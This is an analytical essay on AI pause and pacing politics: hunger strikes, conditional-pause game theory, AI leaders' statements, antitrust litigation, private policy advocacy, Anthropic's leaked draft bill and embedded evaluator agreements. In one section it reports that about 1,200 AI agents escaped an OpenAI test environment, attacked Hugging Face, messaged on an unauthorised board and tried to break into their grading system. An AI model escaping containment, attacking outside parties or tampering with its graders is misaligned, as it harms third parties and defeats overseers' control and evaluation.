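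Michael Trazzi started a second hunger strike, with a different demand, outside Google DeepMind's London office on September 5. *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind* (Remmelt, 2025) reproduced his statement, which called on Demis Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would halt frontier model development if all the other major AI companies agreed to. Trazzi told Waite (2025), in *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI ‘catastrophe’*, that he had looked for a step that would improve the world and that Hassabis might agree to within a couple of weeks. Trazzi fainted and ended his fast within a week, on the advice of two doctors. Denys Sheremet, who had come from Amsterdam to join him, continued fasting.

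In March 2026 Trazzi's group, Stop the AI Race, took the demand to San Francisco, where nearly 200 people marched from Anthropic to OpenAI and xAI. Futurism reported that they wanted "a complete stop to AI development", omitting the condition that rivals also pause. Trazzi had had the same problem in London, where he complained that many people had misunderstood him. His own placard, which read "Google stop the AI race" and mentioned nobody else, may have contributed to the misunderstanding.

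### Why a conditional promise is cheaper

In the prisoner's dilemma, a company that holds back while its rival races gets 0, the worst payoff. A conditional promise removes that danger. The table shows what company A gets, using the payoffs from the earlier example and assuming both companies keep their promises.

| A's choice | B races | B promises to pause if A does | B pauses whatever A does |
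|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses whatever B does | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Promises to pause if B does | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Races | 1 | 1 | 4 |

A never does worse by making the conditional promise than by pausing alone. The promise also does at least as well as racing, unless B would pause regardless, in which case A could get 4 by racing. A company that expects its rivals to race therefore loses nothing by promising.

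Even a company that dislikes the idea of a joint pause can promise to join one at little expected cost if its rivals are unlikely to agree. Suppose its leaders think a pause would cost them $10 billion and that there is a 1% chance of every rival agreeing. The promise then has an expected cost of $100 million, and they get credit for caution immediately. But if four out of five companies have already promised, the fifth would start the pause by joining them and face the full $10 billion cost. The least willing company therefore has good reason to hold out until the end.

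A promise this easy to make is weak evidence of what a company would do. It could still help in an assurance game, where one company needs only to think that the other is more likely than not to hold back in order to hold back itself. The promise would also make it more embarrassing for a chief executive to refuse if a government later invited all the companies to talks.

### What would make it binding

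Nobody can hold a company to a promise to pause if its rivals do without knowing when that promise takes effect. The promise has to specify which companies must stop and what would start the pause, and the companies need a way to check on each other.

Trazzi's letter to Hassabis referred to "all the other major AI companies in the West and China". That could mean five companies or fifteen, and a company leader who didn't want to pause could point to one that had not agreed. A longer list makes the promise safer to make but less likely to take effect.

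Checking matters because two companies that have both promised to pause face the original dilemma again, where each would gain by secretly racing. Suppose A cheats, and B notices after a fraction *d* of the pause has passed and starts racing too. If payoffs build up evenly over time, A gets 4*d* + (1 − *d*), or 1 + 3*d*, whereas it would get 3 by keeping its word. A gains by cheating if *d* is more than two-thirds, so to deter cheating in a six-month pause, B would have to be able to detect it within four months. If A's head start raised its payoff to 2 even after B began racing again, B would have to detect the cheating within three months.

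*Coordinated Pausing*, from the research organisation the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), sets out a more detailed scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain research, and the other developers are told so that they can pause related work too. The developers then analyse the ability and take precautions, and they resume only if they reach certain safety thresholds.

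With a trigger like this, companies that disagree about how dangerous AI is today can still agree on which test result should make them stop. A company that reports a failure also falls less far behind its rivals than it would by stopping alone, because they have to stop too. But a company that does not want to stop has a reason not to look very hard for dangerous abilities.

GovAI's paper describes four versions of the scheme. The first is voluntary and relies on public pressure. In the second, developers agree together to pause under certain conditions, and in the third, they all submit to a single auditor. In the fourth, the law requires them to run the tests and to pause if a model fails. Campaigners could provide the pressure for the first version, but they can't punish a company for ignoring a failed test unless they hear about it. An auditor with access to every company would be more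 likely to find out. The paper concludes that the scheme is promising, but warns that companies would have to find a way to avoid breaking antitrust law.

### What the companies' leaders have said

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, someone asked Hassabis during a panel whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in. "I think so," he replied, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. His answer was close to what Trazzi had asked for four months earlier, which suggests that Trazzi had judged him well. But including every country made the condition much harder to meet, and advocating a pause is less than promising to take part in one. Amodei also told a Davos audience that he would prefer a slower pace, but said that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach.

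By July 2026 Anthropic had retreated from its earlier promise to stop on its own if its models became too dangerous. Such a promise does not depend on what rivals do, but it leaves the company exposed to competition from them. Anthropic's chief executive says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) that the company would stop if it ever ceased to believe that AI could be built safely. Outsiders have no way to check whether that belief has changed.

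In June, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute, argued in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that AI systems might soon be able to design their own successors. They wanted a coordinated mechanism through which leading developers and governments could slow or temporarily pause frontier development, Quartz (2026) reported. Such a mechanism would not commit anyone to pausing, but Anthropic had now publicly asked for something that a conditional pause would need.

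Amodei went further on Saturday, September 12, with the first of his two essays on pacing. He wrote that companies had to improve their models more slowly, and he proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

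Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately. The other two depend on other people.

Three rivals replied the same day. Sam Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote "Dario is right", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Hassabis thought the direction was correct but the details needed working through. Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek did not respond to TheWrap's questions about the proposal.

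None of these statements was the promise the marchers had asked for. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Altman said that progress would still be rapid, but should be slower than it could be. A company could keep a promise to slow down and still release more powerful models every few months, and nobody could know how fast it would have gone otherwise. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred "pacing" to "pause".

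Amodei's plan is stronger on checking, which Trazzi had left out. Once companies had agreed on a limit, evaluators inside each company could see whether it was keeping to that limit. Checking would be much harder between countries. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Amodei ranked the possible agreements by difficulty. The easiest would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, followed by testing before release, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and finally a full pause.

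Amodei compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* replies that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering questions about recipes. Negotiators of the 1963 nuclear test ban had a similar problem and left out underground tests, which nobody could reliably detect from a distance.

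The same article describes a model of a two-player race by researchers from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of its four outcomes, both sides would like to pause but each fears that the other will take advantage, as in the assurance game. A conditional promise suits that situation well. In another outcome, which the researchers call "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up. A conditional promise would not help there, because the laggard would either not make it or break it. In the model, Subversion ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, but restricting the laggard's supply of chips, which Amodei's essay recommends, does not end it.

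Neither the US nor the Chinese government showed much interest that month. President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX", and the state newspaper China Daily likened the proposed agreement to a club that had written its rules before announcing the guest list, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

### What changed their minds

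The September statements followed three years of campaigning, but also a frightening incident in July. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws when about 1,200 AI agents escaped from the test environment. Hundreds of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. They also tried to break into the system that was grading them, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight.

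OpenAI then paused one kind of training, reinforcement learning, and work on its next major model, and slowed other development. It acted without a promise from any rival, which weakens the claim that competition prevents any company from slowing down alone. But this was a temporary response to a specific failure, and a company that has just lost control of its models risks more by continuing than its competitors do.

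GovAI's scheme would have required the other developers to pause related work too. Amodei asked for something similar when he wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it. Anthropic had reason to worry too, because its models had breached several organisations during security tests.

The incident is the best-supported explanation for the change. Amodei gave it as one of his two reasons, along with AI having begun to speed up its own development. Leaders do not always give their real reasons in public, but the timing is consistent with this explanation. Altman said on September 12 that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI "in recent weeks", and Axios had reported in late July that he was talking about a need to slow down.

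Those discussions therefore began before Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in the second week of September, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The resignation could still explain why the leaders spoke when they did. It drew huge attention, and another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, responded by putting the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. By Friday Altman was saying that OpenAI might slow down, preferably along with the rest of the industry, and Amodei's essay appeared the next day.

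Sceptics pointed to Anthropic's financial interests. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and hoped that investors would value it at $2 trillion. The analyst Carolina Milanesi told TheWrap that a company that "sells itself on safety has to say something", and TheWrap added that talk of a slowdown could also lower investors' expectations. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it now wanted to slow, so a joint slowdown could protect its lead.

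These motives fit Anthropic better than its rivals. Karpf describes OpenAI as behind, and Altman postponed the company's share offering until 2027, saying that safety concerns made it a bad time to go public. Google's shares were already publicly traded. Commercial interest may have affected how Amodei worded his proposal, particularly his insistence that progress would still seem fast, but it does not explain why competitors with different interests supported it.

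Campaigners probably influenced the leaders mostly through other people. Amodei's plan borrows the phrase "pacing the frontier" from the July petition by AI company employees and links to the petition. The street protests had no visible influence on the plan, and he mentioned the 2023 call for a pause only to say that it had come too soon.

Protesters may also have influenced companies through public opinion. Jasmine Sun, a writer who discussed the events on ChinaTalk, thought that worries about AI safety had merged over the summer with a much broader anger about data centres. By September, members of Congress had introduced bills to ban superintelligence and to require a way of shutting down dangerous models. A company that fears a ban has more reason to slow down voluntarily. Protesters may have helped create that fear, but their effect would be hard to separate from that of the Hugging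 Face attack.

### Sued for agreeing in public

Six days after the leaders' statements, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs argued that the companies had illegally agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have if they were competing, which made the subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent other subscribers across the country. Their evidence of an agreement is mostly what the four leaders published on September 12, but they also cite the July petition, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

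ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing to restrain themselves, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for rules or an antitrust exemption. This is awkward for Stop the AI Race, because a chief executive who publicly promised to pause if rivals did would give a plaintiff a dated, signed record of one competitor inviting others to hold back.

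American law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explains that an agreement between competitors is automatically illegal if its only purpose is to restrict output, and a safety justification is unlikely to change that. If the restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, courts weigh its benefits against the harm to competition. Companies that agreed to "collectively slow capability development" would therefore be at greater legal risk than companies that did safety research together and each set their own schedule.

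The four statements contained no speed, date or limit, so the plaintiffs may struggle to show that the companies agreed on anything definite. A real conditional pause would be easier to challenge in court because the features that would make it binding, such as named companies and a clear trigger, would also make it look more like a contract between competitors. Embedded evaluators carry much less legal risk because each company can let them in without consulting anyone. That may be one reason the companies adopted them first.

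Amodei had anticipated this problem. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that he wanted the US government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption to begin. They were partly talking about different things, since OpenAI could admit evaluators without a waiver, but agreeing to a joint limit on the rate of progress would be much riskier without one.

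The rules are also unusually unclear. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* reports that in December 2024 the federal authorities withdrew their guidelines on when competitors may work together, and that they had not replaced them by July 2026. It also warns that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a rival's model is allowed onto the market. Others have proposed legislation to protect joint safety work, and Holland & Knight thinks such legislation may be important because existing exemptions cover only part of what a pacing agreement would involve.

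Critics of an exemption mostly distrust the people who would use it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and favour structured safety talks without an exemption. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, said that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules behind an exemption. Gomez has an interest in objecting, since he competes with those companies and their rules might hurt him, but his objection could still be right. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, objects to regulation as well, arguing, as critics of the July petition did, that complicated rules favour large companies.

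Regulation would avoid the antitrust problem and, unlike a voluntary promise, would bind even the company least willing to stop. Amodei wrote that rules covering every American frontier company would be the most effective method of pacing because they would reach those unwilling to cooperate.

### The White House accord and another hunger strike

On September 29, less than three weeks after Amodei's essay, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Amodei has since written that the accord calls for steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. The White House said on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January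 31, 2027.

The government's involvement brought in Meta, which had not publicly joined the September statements. Commitments to the White House are probably also easier to defend in court than a deal between rivals. But a company can form a safety team and hire an auditor without slowing down, and neither step depends on what its competitors do.

In his November essay, Amodei called for legislation that would go further, with embedded evaluators, measures to pace frontier AI development, and speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. A pause that included China would answer that objection, but Amodei also did not want to give up AI's benefits. In June his company, Anthropic, had said that having the option to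 pause temporarily would be good for the world. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected to the whole strategy of leading the industry by example. He argued that Anthropic draws other companies into racing towards superintelligence, while the safety standards it encourages them to copy are still "woefully inadequate".

A few days before that essay appeared, Elliot Callender had begun another hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. He listed eight conditions and promised to leave if any one of them was met, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). One was that Anthropic halt all its AI research and development and spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. Two others depended on governments. Four did not depend on Anthropic or any government, such as Callender's health getting too bad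 or his deciding he had something better to do. Those are sensible precautions for someone who is not eating, but Anthropic could also see from them that the protest might end without a concession.

Anthropic could meet the remaining condition alone. Callender wanted every Anthropic product to carry a warning headed "AI might kill everyone". The company had already told investors about that risk in the prospectus for its share offering, so the label would reveal little new, and Anthropic could add it without delaying a model. The label would still put Anthropic at a disadvantage if customers saw it on Claude and not on ChatGPT. Callender said that if Anthropic agreed, he would take the same demand to OpenAI.

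## Quiet work with officials, lawmakers and companies

Callender wanted as many people as possible to hear his demands. Others who want to influence AI write memos for ministers' advisers, brief lawmakers privately, or study a company's models under a confidentiality agreement. They learn things that nobody would tell a protester, but outsiders struggle to judge what they achieve or what they gave up for access.

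### Three ways to meet an official

The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) is a nonprofit that advises governments. In 2026, one of its co-founders estimated that about 70% of its work is invisible to the public and consists mostly of private memos and letters, each written for a single policymaker.

The co-founder distinguishes three styles of meeting. In the "bazooka" style, the visitor makes every urgent point about AI risk, regardless of what the official needs. A "useful assistant" finds out what the official is working on that month and helps with it, even if it has little to do with catastrophic risk. After weeks or months of such help, the official may call with a question about AI safety. The assistant has then become a trusted adviser, the third style, and can speak more freely. People with technical backgrounds often begin with the bazooka style, as the co-founder did, because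 they think time is short.

Advisers like these cannot threaten a protest. In the earlier model, a company refuses a private request when it would lose 4 by complying and 3 by refusing. CeSIA's method is to reduce the loss from complying. In a typical memo, it tells an official that a measure carries no political risk because another official document already uses the same wording. If that reduces the loss from 4 to 2, the official has a reason to agree without any pressure. This works best for small requests. A memo could make an extra question for companies about their safety practices look routine, but not a ban on superintelligence.

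CeSIA focuses on ministers' advisers and other executive officials because its co-founder thinks the French parliament has little influence over AI. The main law is the EU's AI Act, which the European Parliament has already passed, and the French president is unusually powerful. Perhaps three or four people in the executive matter, and they all know each other. In Britain, prime ministers come from Parliament and backbenchers can force a government to act, so briefing many lawmakers makes more sense there.

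A group can also risk being blunter when more people matter to its goal. Suppose a blunt meeting has a one-in-ten chance of ruining the relationship. A group that briefs 300 lawmakers this way would lose about 30 and could still work with the other 270. A group that briefs three officials would have a 27% chance of losing at least one, and if that official warned the other two, it might lose all three.

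The co-founder concedes that access to a few officials depends on who is in office and can end on election day. France is due to elect a new president in spring 2027.

### Influence that nobody can check

CeSIA's most specific claims are modest. It says it added questions about whistleblower protection and unacceptable levels of risk to the Hiroshima AI Process, an international framework begun by the G7 under which companies report on their safety practices. It also says it helped draft UNESCO's work on "red lines", limits that AI should never cross. The final questions are public, but finding out who suggested them would require earlier drafts or an account from someone who was there.

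The co-founder had opened with a list of much larger achievements in AI governance to show what invisible work can do. A critic who works in the same French circles thought the list made CeSIA look too good, and doubted that its actions had produced even the results for which it claimed partial credit. The co-founder then added a note that CeSIA had not been present for the vast majority of the work behind the listed achievements.

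A colleague raised a different problem, that public pressure may have made officials willing to listen in the first place. The co-founder partly agreed. CeSIA commissioned a poll in which French respondents favoured red lines for AI by nine to one, and it can show an adviser the result in private as evidence that a measure is safe to support.

The critic's more serious objection was that nobody corrects private mistakes. When a protest goes badly, reporters and other campaigners criticise it, and the organisers can learn from that. A clumsy private adviser may never find out why an official stopped replying. Because so few officials matter, one group's bad meeting can also make them unwilling to meet other groups, which may not find out why either. The argument is strong because it follows from CeSIA's own reasons for concentrating on a few people.

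Advisers who need to be invited back also have reason to leave out what officials don't want to hear. CeSIA measures its success partly by how often official documents cite its recommendations. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI objects that officials cite language they already find acceptable, so a high count may mean that the advisers have adapted to the officials rather than influenced them.

Advisers can be useful without hiding what they want. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argues in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* for proposals that reduce AI risks and "genuinely" serve an official's other goals. For example, a government that cares mainly about security may want to prepare for AI-assisted attacks on power stations, and this would also help it notice early signs of worse dangers. Whittlestone warns against presenting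 a safety policy under false pretences. The French critic similarly wanted advisers to explain what they believe and why, so that officials trust them for being right. CeSIA's co-founder accepts that an adviser who never gets round to explaining the risks is just a sycophant.

### ControlAI's private meetings and public list

ControlAI also meets politicians in private, but then asks them to sign a public statement on the risk from superintelligence. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* counts 125 British signatories by May 5, 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. The signatories in the Commons made up about 7% of MPs.

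ControlAI got the signatures from more than 160 meetings, almost all of which it arranged by contacting people it did not know. It got roughly three signatures for every four meetings, which is a high rate, although politicians who agree to meet such a group are probably more sympathetic than the rest.

ControlAI also gave its supporters tools for writing to lawmakers. Its British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, which the same study estimates led directly to about 5 to 10 signatures. Most of the signatures therefore came from the meetings.

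The campaign has since spread beyond Britain. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, wrote in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026) that the group had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices by March 2026. Miotti also credits the group with two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian parliament. The briefings may well have led to the hearings, since Miotti and a colleague testified there, but lawmakers had other reasons to be interested in AI by then.

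ControlAI's public list of signatories deals with some of the objections to CeSIA's approach. Outsiders can count the signatures, ask the signatories what they meant and notice if the campaign stalls. A hesitant MP can see that others have already signed. ControlAI also has less reason to flatter anyone, because losing a few politicians out of hundreds would do it little harm. It tells politicians plainly that superintelligence could cause human extinction and that countries should prohibit it.

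But the people with the most power usually can't sign. A minister has to keep to the government's position, and an adviser has no public position. ControlAI briefed the prime minister's office, but a list of signatories wouldn't show that. Its list is therefore better evidence of support in Parliament than of influence over the government.

Signing a statement also commits a lawmaker to much less than voting for a law. ControlAI's supporters have begun to go further. An MP tabled an amendment that would create legal powers to deal with catastrophic AI risk, apparently a first for the British Parliament, but the Commons had not considered it when the study of ControlAI's outreach appeared.

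### Public letters on two California bills

Companies also work quietly with lawmakers, and they have more money for it. SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to lawmakers that it would support the bill if they amended it. Above all, it wanted the state to hold companies responsible after a catastrophe instead of enforcing safety rules before any harm occurred. Lawmakers made several of the changes, and in August Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should handle such risks. Newsom vetoed it in September.

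A year later Wiener had a narrower bill, SB 53, which relied mostly on disclosure. Developers would have to publish their safety policies, report serious incidents within 15 days and share some internal assessments with the state in confidence. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, Anthropic still preferred a federal law but endorsed the bill, explaining that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". The month before, OpenAI had written to Newsom asking California to treat companies that followed certain European or federal arrangements as complying with the state's rules.

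These letters are public, so critics can compare what each company wanted with what it got. It is much harder to find out what company lobbyists said in private. California makes companies disclose how much they spend on lobbying and which bills they lobbied on, but not what they asked for. A company could praise a bill in a letter and spend its meetings trying to weaken it, and its disclosures would not reveal the difference. In October 2026, a leak allowed outsiders to compare public and private positions on a federal bill.

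### Anthropic's leaked draft

In June 2026 Anthropic told Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026). Anthropic then turned its policy proposals into a draft bill and shared it confidentially with a few congressional offices. Politico published the draft on October 16.

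*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal court. Independent evaluators would inspect the companies, which could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

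Many AI safety advocates were furious. They compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft would let evaluators certify themselves, without the standards or licences in the FRONTIER Act. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer companies the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Commerce Department could not tighten the rules later, because the draft gave it no power to set standards for evaluators or for safe models.

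Nathan Calvin of Encode objected most strongly to the draft's instructions for judges. The draft would require a court to consider the harm that blocking a model might do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm that might follow if the model stayed available. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make dangerous models harder to block than they are under existing law.

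Bullock was more generous than most critics. In reactions Zvi Mowshowitz collected in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" and pointed out that other frontier companies had not proposed a bill. The draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on what evaluators could see. Bullock also thought that someone who took safety seriously might still want to limit the power to shut down models, in case a president used it against a company he disliked. Anthropic had reason to worry about this because the government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks that June.

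Others thought the draft was too strict. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that its lower threshold for counting a system as a frontier model could affect much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups, according to the Russian-language article *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* (2026).

On some points, Anthropic's private position differed less from its public one than the anger suggests. The limits of 50 casualties and $1 billion came from California's law, which Anthropic had publicly endorsed, and the company had argued since 2024 against giving a government broad powers to act before harm occurred. The biggest gap was over state laws. Infobae's *Anthropic pidió al Congreso de EEUU una ley de IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had said in June that it would accept a federal law replacing state ones only if that law was at least as strong as the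 company's own safety framework. Wiener, who could compare the two only because the draft had leaked, questioned whether it met that standard.

### The promised rewording

Two days after publication, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied on X to the critics. He said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would clarify that states should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators. He also said it was "probably time" to look again at the casualty threshold, and that the company was thinking about how to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which developers choose the easiest evaluator to satisfy. Cimino still wanted a court to approve any order blocking a model, to guard against abuse.

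The criticism clearly caused this response, since Cimino answered its main points one by one. Few other concessions by AI companies are so easy to trace to critics. But he promised only a better draft, which would not guarantee a better law, and Anthropic had not published a new text by October 22.

Cimino defended circulating the draft privately, saying that congressional offices had wanted to see Anthropic's ideas as a bill and that early feedback from policymakers was important. He added that the draft left out some things the company would like passed. This is a normal way to write laws. Semafor described AI companies and advocacy groups commenting to Senate staff on another unreleased draft, and the FRONTIER Act came out of months of private bargaining between Obernolte and Trahan, according to LawAI. In such talks, a politician can try out a compromise before having to defend it to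 supporters, as Stasavage's work on closed-door negotiations would predict.

The two representatives, however, then released their text as a discussion draft and invited comments before introducing it, so critics could object before any vote without relying on a leak. Anthropic skipped that step, so when its bargaining text leaked, it looked like a secret. The leak also took away the company's chance to explain what it hoped to add.

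Mowshowitz was not persuaded that the draft was only a starting point. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he replied that people who circulate a bill are asking for what is in it. His argument is the stronger one, because opponents of regulation will try to weaken whatever a safety-minded company proposes, so a company that begins with a compromise is likely to end up with less than that compromise.

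### Who lets the evaluators in?

The draft would have let AI companies choose and pay their own inspectors, as they already do because no law gives outside evaluators the right to enter. After Amodei promised in September to admit evaluators, and OpenAI followed, both companies had to negotiate the details with the people who would judge them.

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But as recently as October 5, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, The Indian Express). The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One idea was to have company employees watch the evaluators work. This might protect secrets, but it probably wouldn't encourage staff to speak frankly.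 Anthropic said the sources' description did not fit all its discussions. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve whole reports.

Anthropic had softened its position with some evaluators by October 8, several days before Reuters published its story, so the story can't have caused the first change, although reporters' questions might have. A public promise by Anthropic's chief executive and a letter signed by more than 200 researchers had given the company more lasting reasons to be flexible. The letter set out evaluators' minimum conditions, including control over their own findings and protection from retaliation.

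On October 15 Anthropic announced terms with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. A month later OpenAI announced four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI. METR's terms come from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Apollo describes its team in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's publication terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

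| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| What the company can remove | Narrowly defined information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable |
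| What the evaluator can say about it | Can publicly question a redaction | Can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

OpenAI adds a rule about conversations with its staff. If an engineer tells Apollo about a safety problem, Apollo can publish the information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Engineers may talk more openly if they know a careless remark won't appear in a report. The rule also makes it harder for Apollo to publish a true account that OpenAI prefers not to confirm.

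OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. *Gender Shades* gave companies advance notice too, but it could set its own publication date because it tested software that any customer could buy access to. Evaluators who need to see unreleased models and training records don't have that freedom.

Two of OpenAI's other arrangements are narrower still. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will publish its findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of all four firms but argued that the terms fell short of Sam Altman's September promise to match the employee-level access that Anthropic had offered.

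Anthropic is also less open with other evaluators than METR's terms suggest. Evaluators at Anthropic's lowest level of access examine one narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report on these terms. Evaluators at the next level see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can still redact. METR's publication rights are similar to theirs, but its access is much wider.

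Money creates another form of dependence. Anthropic will pay the consulting company Accenture to evaluate it, but said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them (NDTV, *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*). METR could survive losing a client's money more easily than losing that access.

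### What access costs an evaluator

METR relied on internal documents, written answers and interviews for a 2025 review of Anthropic. For METR's 2026 assessment, Anthropic also supplied internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Nobody could have calculated this from public information, and a company calling for the industry to slow down might not want to publicise it.

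Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Readers therefore had to take much of the reasoning on trust, though METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table describing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. Not helping others go faster is a reasonable safety argument, but it also protects Anthropic's business, and outsiders cannot tell which consideration decided any particular redaction. McCandlish added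 that this project was separate from the new arrangement for embedded evaluators, so METR's next reports may contain more.

METR was willing to disagree with its host, Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but it also concludes that those models may plausibly have crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research.

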